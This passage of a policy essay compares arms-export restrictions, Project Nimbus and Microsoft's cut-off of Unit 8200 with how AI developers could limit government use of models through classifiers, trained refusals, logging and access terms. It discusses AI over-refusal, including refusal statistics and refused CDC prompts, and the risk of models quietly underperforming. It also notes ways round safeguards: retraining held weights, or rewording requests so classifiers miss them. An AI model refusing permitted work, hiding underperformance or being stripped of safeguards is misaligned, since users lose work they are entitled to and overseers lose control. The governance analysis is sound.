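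Between 1976 and March 2012, neither the president nor Congress formally found a substantial violation. Administrations instead said that one "may" have occurred, and sometimes paused deliveries. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, President Reagan held back fighter aircraft and released them in August. After Israel used cluster bombs in Lebanon, the United States banned their export to Israel from 1982 to 1988. When Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, the Ford administration stopped offering new contracts, but equipment already on order kept arriving.

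Congress took its strongest action against Turkey, which used American equipment when it invaded Cyprus in 1974. It imposed an arms embargo, then partly lifted it in October 1975. In 1978, with Turkish troops still on the island, it authorised President Carter to end the embargo. An embargo can penalise a buyer for a breach, but it does not disable the weapons the buyer already has.

The United States also checks on weapons after delivery. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2025) describes two programmes, the Pentagon's Golden Sentry for government-to-government sales and the State Department's Blue Lantern for sales by companies. Under Golden Sentry, embassy staff make routine checks every quarter and count the most sensitive items by serial number every year.

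These checks are better at detecting missing missiles than at detecting how the buyer used the rest. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, repeats GAO's 2022 finding that the monitoring was not designed to detect use for unauthorised purposes. US officials learned of 12 possible violations from the news or social media, and of 15 from the buyers.

By February 2025 the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 incidents, but the State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. Some of the incidents were probably minor, since the wrong lock on a storeroom door can count as a violation. Others sound serious, such as the alleged transfer of a military vehicle to a terrorist organisation. The official responsible for that case could not remember it. GAO examined 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion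 in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation.

The State Department paused security assistance to one country after an unauthorised transfer, so breaking the terms can have consequences. But a seller that values the relationship has a reason not to look closely for violations. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the buyer. A developer whose largest customer is a defence ministry would face the same temptation.

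In one of the 12 incidents, the State Department decided that suspicious use of an aircraft was not a violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on its use.

### Swiss consent to re-export

A re-export term restricts whom the buyer may pass a weapon to. Swiss law has required buyers to sign a declaration that they will not transfer Swiss weapons to another country without permission. In 2022 Germany wanted to give Ukraine about 12,400 rounds for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank. Swiss companies had supplied the rounds to the German army decades earlier on the condition that it would not re-export them, according to Euronews (2022).

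Switzerland refused in June and again in November to allow the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine. The Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research's *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022) gives two legal grounds. Neutrality law requires Switzerland to treat the warring states equally, and the Swiss War Materiel Act prohibits supplying a country involved in an international armed conflict.

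Germany complied with Switzerland's re-export condition even though it had the ammunition in its stores and a strong reason to send it, and Switzerland could not physically have stopped the shipment. Germany would have struggled to send the ammunition secretly, because it had openly asked for permission and its aid to Ukraine drew constant attention. Ignoring the Swiss condition would also have weakened the re-export conditions that Germany puts on its own weapons, including the Leopard tanks that other countries wanted to send to Ukraine.

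In February 2023 Germany instead ordered 300,000 new rounds, half of them for Ukraine, from the manufacturer Rheinmetall for €168 million, Defense News (2023) reported. The first batch was on its way in September, ten months after the second refusal. Swiss law had kept the old rounds out of Ukraine, but it did not stop experts in Switzerland from helping Rheinmetall move production to Germany, according to the company's *Made in Germany* (2023).

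*Ukraine*, a statement from the Swiss economic affairs secretariat (SECO), explains that Swiss firms could still send parts to European arms makers, even if the finished weapons might later go to Ukraine. An AI developer that sells through an integrator faces a similar gap in its restrictions.

Swiss arms makers lost business because of the refusals. Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe* reports that the Netherlands stopped buying Swiss weapons and Germany excluded Swiss manufacturers from a large order. Swiss arms exports fell by 27% in 2023, although much of the drop came from the end of a single contract with Qatar. They rose by 43% in 2025, mainly because of shipments to Germany, according to The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*. The buyers' anger seems to have done less lasting damage to sales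 than the industry feared.

It did help to change the law. Switzerland had enforced its restriction, but then gave up most of it for future contracts with its main customers. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of Swiss voters approved looser rules for 36 mostly Western countries. These buyers will no longer have to promise to keep Swiss weapons out of conflict zones, according to Los Angeles Times' *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026). The change is not retroactive, so the old restriction still applies to weapons that European countries have already bought and might want to give Ukraine.

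### The Nimbus contract

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Important parts of the contract remain secret. Much of what is public comes from leaked finance ministry documents, which +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian described in an investigation republished by The Wire.

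According to those documents, Israel may use any service it likes as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The companies may not restrict that use, even if it breaches their own terms of service, and would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did. Nimbus therefore bars the companies from withdrawing the service and comes close to allowing "any lawful use" under laws that the customer itself writes.

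Google says that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern its Project Nimbus contract with Israel. But an Israeli government overview, quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), states that only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. The adjusted terms are confidential and may keep some of Google's rules. Even those rules might not restrain Israel much, because an internal Google report, obtained for The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), acknowledged that any conflict between the company's terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the government's favour.

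Google also expected to have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the service. A team of Israeli employees with security clearances would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company. They might therefore learn of misuse without being able to tell the executives who could respond to it. Amazon says it has no visibility into its customers' workloads.

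The contract also reportedly limits outside scrutiny. If a foreign court ordered either company to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, the company was to alert Israel by sending it a payment based on the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denies that it compels companies to break the law.

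Before Google signed the contract, its lawyers, policy staff and consultants warned that the service could be linked to human rights violations in the West Bank, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. One consultancy advised withholding AI tools from the Israeli military, but The Intercept reported in 2022 that the defence ministry could use the full range of Google Cloud's AI tools.

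The public evidence of misuse is less specific than in Microsoft's case. Israeli security sources said that the army had used Nimbus infrastructure extensively, and a commander credited the companies' services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. These statements show military use, but they don't show an act that the contract forbids, and the reported terms forbid few acts.

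The companies won the contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they accepted these conditions. Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years, and Google has little opportunity to leave. Both companies agreed to this two years before the war began, so they could not have known how Israel would use the service during it.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of service

Microsoft sold to the Israeli military under separate contracts, and its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing vast quantities of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The allegations covered calls in both Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The Associated Press had reported on the military's use of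 Azure earlier that year (The New Arab).

Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. On 25 September, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. He said the company's privacy commitments prevented it from looking at the customer's content, so it had examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the reporting, including details of how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands.

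Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft had the records to check the story, but reporters had to tell it what to look for. It withdrew the services seven weeks after the August report.

By then, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud. It did so quickly after the first story, according to Guardian reporting cited in the Jewish News article *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's platform. The Nimbus terms would have prevented Amazon from blocking access as Microsoft did. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and in October Human Rights Watch and other rights groups published a letter urging the company to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses.

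Microsoft enforced a use restriction against a foreign military in wartime, relying on little more than its standard terms and business records. But the surveillance programme probably continued without Microsoft's product.

### Leverage, continuing supply and sight of the use

These cases show that a seller can sometimes restrict how a state uses what it buys, and they suggest why some restrictions held better than others.

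| Case | What the seller could withhold | What the seller could see | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arms sales | Future weapons and parts | Stocks, but seldom how the buyer used them | The US sometimes paused deliveries and often took no visible action |
| Swiss ammunition | Permission and future sales | A public request for consent | Germany complied, then made its own rounds |
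| Nimbus | Reportedly nothing, without breaching the contract | Very little | The companies had signed most of it away |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | A running service | Its own business records | Microsoft enforced it and the unit moved its data |

A state seller can tie a contract to alliances, aid and its reputation. A developer has almost none of this leverage over its home government, which can regulate it, investigate it or exclude it from government contracts. A developer may have more freedom with a foreign customer, as Microsoft did with Israel. None of the four cases involves a company holding its own government to a limit, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI could do so in a serious confrontation.

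A developer's strongest leverage over a government is its ability to stop supplying the model. A fighter aircraft can fly until it needs parts, but a developer that provides its model only through the cloud can cut a customer off at once. If the government has a copy of the model on its own computers, the developer is closer to the position of a Swiss ammunition maker and can refuse only the next delivery.

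A cut-off is more effective the longer the customer takes to replace the product. Germany needed ten months, and Unit 8200 seems to have needed weeks at most. Losing a model for even a few days could hinder someone attempting a coup, provided no other supplier is already connected.

A developer could in principle see far more of how a customer uses its product than an arms seller can, because a hosted model receives each request in words. In practice, a zero data retention term may rule this out, and few of the developer's staff could see requests on a classified network. Microsoft's review suggests a modest minimum, in which the developer could keep records of how much the customer uses and which features, and have a right to investigate credible outside reports. American arms contracts have reserved a similar right since 1999.

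AI developers can also enforce restrictions in a way that the sellers in these cases could not. A developer can train a model to refuse a forbidden request when the user makes it, even if nobody at the company sees the request. Ammunition works for whoever loads it, and the seller learns of a forbidden use only afterward, if at all.

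## Who runs the model and its safeguards

The effect of a contract's terms depends on who runs the model and its safeguards. A limit on government use does little if only the government can see or stop that use. If the developer's own software can block lawful requests, a promise to serve every lawful purpose also does little.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose an analyst at a defence agency wants a model to list everyone who mentions a protest in a batch of intercepted messages. The analyst signs in, and the account's permissions determine which models and data are available. The software usually adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, which might describe the users as cleared intelligence staff. A classifier may then screen the request and block or flag it.

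If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because the developer trained it to turn down such requests. Another classifier may check the answer before the analyst sees it. The system may log the exchange, and a human reviewer may later read whatever the classifiers flagged. An update can change any of these safeguards, so the system may later allow a request it once blocked.

Several companies may share these points of control. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June draft distinguished the developer that trains a model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures its prompts and guardrails, and the provider that delivers the finished product to users. One company can do all four jobs. The table covers three common arrangements.

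| Point of control | Developer hosts the model | Integrator hosts the model | Government holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | Agency chooses users; developer can suspend the whole account | Agency and integrator | Agency |
| Classifiers | Developer | Integrator | Agency, which can remove them |
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer, though the integrator's system prompt can influence them | Developer at first; agency can retrain the model |
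| Logs | Developer, if the contract lets it keep them | Integrator or agency | Agency |
| Human review | Developer's cleared staff | Integrator's or agency's staff | Agency |
| Updates | Developer | Developer supplies them; integrator installs them | Agency decides whether to install them |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard in the table that stays with the model wherever it runs. But engineers who hold the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, usually for a small fraction of what it cost to build. A contract could forbid this, but the developer would probably never learn of a breach.

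### OpenAI's cloud service and Claude Gov

OpenAI says it holds most of these points under its Pentagon agreement. It says it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, supplies its models only through the cloud, and can run and update classifiers to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the department use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI does not specify whether either group can stop a request.

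If the full contract supports this description, OpenAI can enforce its limits immediately, without going to court. But a classifier processes only text, so it could catch a request to track a named American yet miss the same request if the analyst gives a phone number instead of a name. It also cannot detect what officials do with an answer afterwards.

The engineers are an uncertain check too. A February amendment obtained by The Intercept lets OpenAI place them in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", where their job is to help government staff install and use the system. If they saw misuse, secrecy rules might prevent them from telling OpenAI's executives, a problem Google expected with its own cleared staff under Project Nimbus.

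The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. That may mean little, since the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Anthropic had far less control over Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security customers, which the Pentagon has used through partners' platforms since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) gives the fullest description. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. The court called Anthropic's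 usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

An earlier account conflicts with this. The blogger thezvi, drawing partly on private sources, wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests outright, and that Anthropic engineers working with the customer could monitor queries. The court's version is more credible because it rests on sworn evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic had a reason to play down its control, but the government had the opposite interest and did not dispute the evidence.

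Anthropic therefore relied on strict wording that it could not enforce technically, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and says it kept the technical means to enforce it. OpenAI made a similar comparison, saying that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

The Information reported that Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google told Bloomberg that the deal provides access through an API, an interface that lets the customer's software send requests to a model (Bloomberg Government, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). A company can run the service while the customer decides how strict its safeguards are, so cloud hosting alone does not guarantee the developer's control.

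### When a classifier blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". These provisions could conflict if, for example, a classifier blocked a lawful request to analyse the movements of foreign dock workers. Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, concludes that which provision would prevail depends on unpublished contract language.

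OpenAI could argue that the contract permits the Pentagon to use the system without promising that the system will perform every task, and that its safety stack is one of the protocols the contract mentions. The Pentagon could reply that a classifier changed only a week ago is not "well-established", and that "all lawful purposes" means little if the supplier can block a lawful one. OpenAI's argument would be much stronger if the contract itself granted "full discretion", but that phrase comes from OpenAI's description of the deal and does not appear in the clauses it published.

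According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the phrase "all legal use" because both believed the phrase would make it unlawful to design a safety stack that deliberately refuses legal and otherwise safe requests. thezvi does not vouch for that legal view. If it is right, OpenAI's classifiers could block a surveillance request only when the law or another contract term also forbids it, and OpenAI's discretion would add little to the written limits.

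GSA's March draft would have settled the question in the government's favour by banning policy-based refusals, though GSA has since withdrawn the ban. Gibson Dunn, in *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), read the ban as covering filters and guardrails "at the inference level", meaning those that operate while the model is answering.

A better contract would list the kinds of requests that a classifier may block even when lawful. The developer could freely improve its detection of those requests, but would need the customer's agreement to add a new kind to the list. A panel with security clearances could decide disputed blocks within a day.

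The contract should also cover requests to loosen the safeguards. Under a term like Google's, an official could ask for weaker filters by telephone, and a chief executive seeking favour with the president could agree without telling anyone else. The contract could make such a secret deal harder by requiring a named official to make the request in writing and more than one person at the company to approve it.

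### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has sought influence over refusals as well as classifiers. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes document P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The work OpenAI must deliver under this version includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates".

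OpenAI says it never agreed to that language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Within days the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but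 could not say when.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since negotiators routinely exchange drafts and the other party to the contract supports it. But it doesn't explain why the government's lawyer confirmed the wrong document, and the Pentagon's denial covers only active contracts. The version signed on 27 February has the same heading on mission models, but the government redacted all the text under it. Publishing that text would show what OpenAI now has to deliver.

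The phrase is also ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf thought it probably meant a model with few safeguards or none. More innocently, it could mean that the Pentagon wanted a model that would do ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise air strikes, and an air force could not use a targeting model that refused such requests.

Civilian agencies have had similar trouble. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected Anthropic of malice or even negligence, and the company worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

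A contract that calls for "minimal" refusals needs to define the term. It could require the model to refuse no more than one per cent of an agreed set of lawful test requests, and to refuse every request in a second set, which might include requests for help planning the arrest of judges. A single target for reducing all refusals would reward a developer for removing the second kind as well as the first.

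### How zero data retention blinds the developer

Under a zero-data-retention term, classifiers can still block requests as they arrive, but the developer keeps no records and so cannot review earlier ones. Misuse often becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an official might ask for legislators' home addresses on Monday, police shift patterns on Wednesday and a plan for road closures the week after. A classifier that judges each request separately could pass all three.

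Without records, the developer also cannot investigate a newspaper report, prove a breach, or improve its classifiers using cases they missed. According to The Intercept, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that more than 600 Google employees opposed their company's classified deal partly because Google would lose the ability to monitor use.

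Governments have good reasons to want these terms. A record of everything a defence ministry asked the model would reveal the ministry's plans to any spy who obtained it. It would also concentrate power in the developer by giving its leaders detailed knowledge of the ministry's operations.

GSA's March draft was less absolute. Its "eyes off" rule would have let the supplier's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could have seen each time they did. But the draft classed logs as government data, which the supplier would have had to delete at the end of the contract. Mondaq notes that the final clause leaves metadata and logs out of its definition of a model's outputs. That may let developers keep more records of use, as long as those records don't reproduce the requests themselves.

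One possible compromise would use Claude Gov's risk scores. The government could keep the full exchanges and send the developer a weekly count of high-risk requests by category. If a count rose suddenly, the developer could ask a cleared reviewer to examine the rise. The agency would still control the counting system, so the developer would need some assurance that nobody had switched it off or changed its settings.

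### Rules of behaviour for government models

Trained refusals work even when the developer can't see how the model is used, so a classified deployment depends heavily on the rules that guide them. Forethought favours rules that bind the model itself. One proposal, law-following AI, is to train government systems to obey the law and not merely their instructions. A narrower proposal is to require that they never help to undermine the constitutional order.

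Governments already set rules for how the AI they buy must behave. A US executive order requires the systems that agencies use to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and Forethought would like Congress to refine those requirements and write them into statute. A rule against helping with a coup could be set in the same way.

Law-following AI raises difficult questions about which laws a model should follow and how likely it must be that an action is illegal before the model refuses. The hardest case may be a system prompt stating that government lawyers have approved an operation. A model that always accepts such statements offers no more protection than an "any lawful use" clause, but if it never accepts them, the developer's interpretation of the law, fixed during training, overrides the government's.

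The model should accept official legal opinions on contested questions, but not on a short list of clear ones. For example, it should refuse to help defy a court order or keep a president in office after the term ends, even if a lawyer writes a memorandum defending it. The developer and the government could agree on the list before signing the contract, and publish it.

Over-refusal is the main practical obstacle, because even a very accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when illegal requests are rare. Suppose officials send a model a million requests a day, of which 20 serve an illegal plan. A rule that catches 90 per cent of the illegal requests and blocks one lawful request in a thousand would stop 18 illegal requests and about 1,000 lawful ones. Fewer than one in fifty refusals would be correct, and officials would soon demand a looser model.

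Forethought proposes testing draft rules on many borderline cases and building wide support for a minimal set. Narrower rules make mistaken refusals less likely, because a lawful request rarely resembles a plan to detain a legislature. The model can also ask for a second official's approval before it refuses, which makes a mistake much less harmful.

The model should also refuse openly. If it quietly did a task badly instead of declining it, its users might not notice. A contract could require the model to tell users when it declines all or part of a task, and require the developer to test for hidden underperformance. An open refusal lets a commander turn to other means in time, and an honest official can report it.

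### Switching off a model in the middle of an operation

The Pentagon objected to supplier control mainly because a company might use that control during a war. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

The fear that Anthropic could shut down Claude Gov while it was in use had no technical basis. Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government conceded it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way.

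The government then shifted its argument to future models. According to Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's lawyer said that inspectors can take apart a rifle but not a frontier model, and that each new version gives the developer a chance to add an undisclosed guardrail. Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court took this seriously. "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," he said in May (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

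New versions pose a risk whichever developer supplies them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use, and that the Pentagon never explained why this testing was inadequate. Testing would probably catch a guardrail that blocks common military tasks, but it is less likely to catch behaviour designed to appear only in rare circumstances.

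The fear of a sudden shutdown applies more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's, because a company that hosts the model and can change its classifiers at will could presumably interrupt an operation. Tillipman found it ironic that the Pentagon, after objecting to a private company's constraints, seemed to accept them in this form.

Notice periods are the simplest remedy. GSA's March draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days' access to a new major version before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days for a minor version. It also required notice within seven days of finding a change that weakened guardrails. Such periods suit routine updates, but if a developer had to give a month's notice before suspending service, the suspension would come too late to stop a coup that took only a few days.

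An agreed fallback model would protect operations better. The government could keep an older version it has already tested on computers the developer can't reach, and use it if the main service stops. But someone planning a coup could switch to the fallback too, so it should keep its trained refusals, and the contract could limit its use to a few days and to missions already under way.

The government also needs a reliable way to stop the system itself. MeriTalk reports that the final GSA clause requires "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight and intervention. In its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". According to thezvi, Anthropic's lawyers thought that wording would let the Pentagon decide that no such ability was appropriate.

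Shared authorisation is the most promising way to handle an emergency suspension. The developer could stop the service at once only if a second person agreed, such as a judge or a cleared official outside the military chain of command. The developer and that second person could also approve urgent exceptions to a use restriction. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon telephone the company for such exceptions in real time, but a commander would understandably object to waiting for a private firm to answer. A duty officer who was available at all hours and had to respond within minutes would meet much of that objection.

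Shared authorisation would not help if the chief executive and the head of government were working together, so neither should be able to appoint or dismiss the second authoriser.

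## Who gets access to the strongest models, and when

Access terms determine who gets a model and how long before everyone else, while use restrictions and trained refusals limit what people can do with a model they already have.

Sole or early access is a form of power even if every use is lawful, because much official work is competitive. A ministry with a better model than its critics can find weaknesses in their case before they find any in its own. An agency that learns of a flaw in widely used software a month before the software's maker can alone choose whether to exploit it or report it. A list of forbidden uses would rarely cover either advantage. Forethought worries that exclusive access could help someone prepare a coup, but these smaller advantages arrive much sooner.

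A shortage of computing power can also limit access. In April 2026 about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company wanted to add about 70 more. The White House objected on security grounds, and some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new users without hampering the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

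### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before their developers release them. It has had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their terms to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. Congress had not written CAISI into law, so the executive could redirect or close it.

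CAISI's purpose is to measure what models can do and what security risks they pose. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

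Giving testers the least restricted version of a model is sensible, since they can't find out whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try. But this also gives access to people whose home agencies might want that version for other work. NIST's announcement mentions no rule against operational use. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) describes the Pentagon's classified-network agreements as separate from this testing, but that separation does not stop an official from misusing a test account.

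### The June order and the August framework

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route by directing officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

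The government's 30 days of access come before release to the trusted partners. If the partners then have the model for two months before the public does, the government gets it three months before the public. The order also makes access subject to appropriate "use" requirements without specifying any, and nothing in it stops an agency from using the model in its own work during the early-access period. A developer's own agreement may therefore have to set the limits, and Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) advises developers to look carefully at permitted uses and at the scope and duration of access.

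The NSA has the awkward double role of defending American networks and breaking into foreign ones. It was among the early users of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The lower its director sets the threshold, the more models the agency may see early.

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and presented it on 4 August to a group including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on reports and on people familiar with the briefing. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though one source said it defined neither term clearly. Developers submit a version close to launch, officials from several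 agencies review it in high-security environments, and the system logs access in detail. The names of the trusted partners are secret.

Reports also mention limits on employees' access during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. A developer's staff can use a model before anyone outside the company. If Nolan is right, the framework limits that head start, which the other arrangements do not address.

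CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework on 10 September. On 9 September, 28 groups from the left and right had asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that Congress could not write good rules for frontier AI without seeing the rules the executive branch was already using.

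### How voluntary the arrangements are

The June order rules out any mandatory licence, but two episodes that month showed that this settled little about access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company believed was a minor way around Fable's safeguards. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Officials eased the restrictions around the start of July, according to DW.

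Less than two weeks after the Anthropic directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 organisations. OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after CAISI had done more testing. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

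That describes the order correctly, but OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a request. A rival had just lost its two best products overnight because of export controls, which the order does not touch. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) also anticipated that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice.

### The British memoranda

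The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published its memoranda with three developers. None is legally binding. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) goes furthest on access, giving the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, "priority technical access" to frontier models. It runs for 36 months and provides that taking part will neither help nor hurt Google's bids for public contracts. The two sides also say they do not intend to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in later purchases. These terms matter because the memorandum also discusses a "Gemini for Government" offer to departments.

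The other two agreements are looser. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) includes a possible information-sharing programme with AISI and possible joint work in justice, defence and security. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues existing research with AISI and adds work on public services.

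| Arrangement | Who gets access | Purpose | Binding? | Is operational use kept apart from testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Testing and research | Developers join by choice | No rule announced |
| June order | The government, then partners it helps choose | Assessing cyber capabilities, strengthening defences | No | Only through unspecified "use" requirements |
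| August framework | Officials from several agencies, then secret partners | Review before release | No | Unknown, though access is logged |
| UK and Google DeepMind | AISI | Security research | No | No rule, but the recipient is a research body |
| UK and OpenAI | No model access promised | Sharing information on capabilities and risks | No | Not addressed |
| UK and Anthropic | AISI, through an existing partnership | Research on capabilities and risks | No | Not addressed |

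Britain's main advantage is that anyone can read what its government asked for. But neither the British memoranda nor the American arrangements contain any commitments to legislatures or courts.

### A month ahead of the overseer

Suppose an intelligence agency receives a new model on 1 March, and the staff of its congressional oversight committee receive it on 31 March. On 20 March the agency asks the committee to approve a programme that combines several government databases. Its lawyers have used the new model to draft the request, predict each member's questions from past hearings and prepare the answers. They have also run the draft through the older model that the committee's staff use, and reworded every passage it flagged.

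Each of these steps is lawful, and a diligent lawyer might think them good practice. But on the day of the hearing, the committee's tool finds nothing wrong with the request, as the agency knew in advance. Eleven days later, the staff might learn from the new model that two of the databases together reveal the home address of everyone who has applied for a protest permit. By then the programme is running, which usually makes it harder to stop than it would have been to refuse.

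If the committee had received the model on 1 March, the agency could still have rehearsed against it and would have known its own databases better than the committee did. But the agency would have found it much harder to hide a defect from a committee using a model as capable as the one used for the drafting.

The agency's one-month head starts add up. If five developers each release two covered models a year and the windows don't overlap, the agency is ahead of the committee for 300 days a year. The real figure would be lower, since some of those models would be no better than what the committee already had.

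### Terms that would spread access

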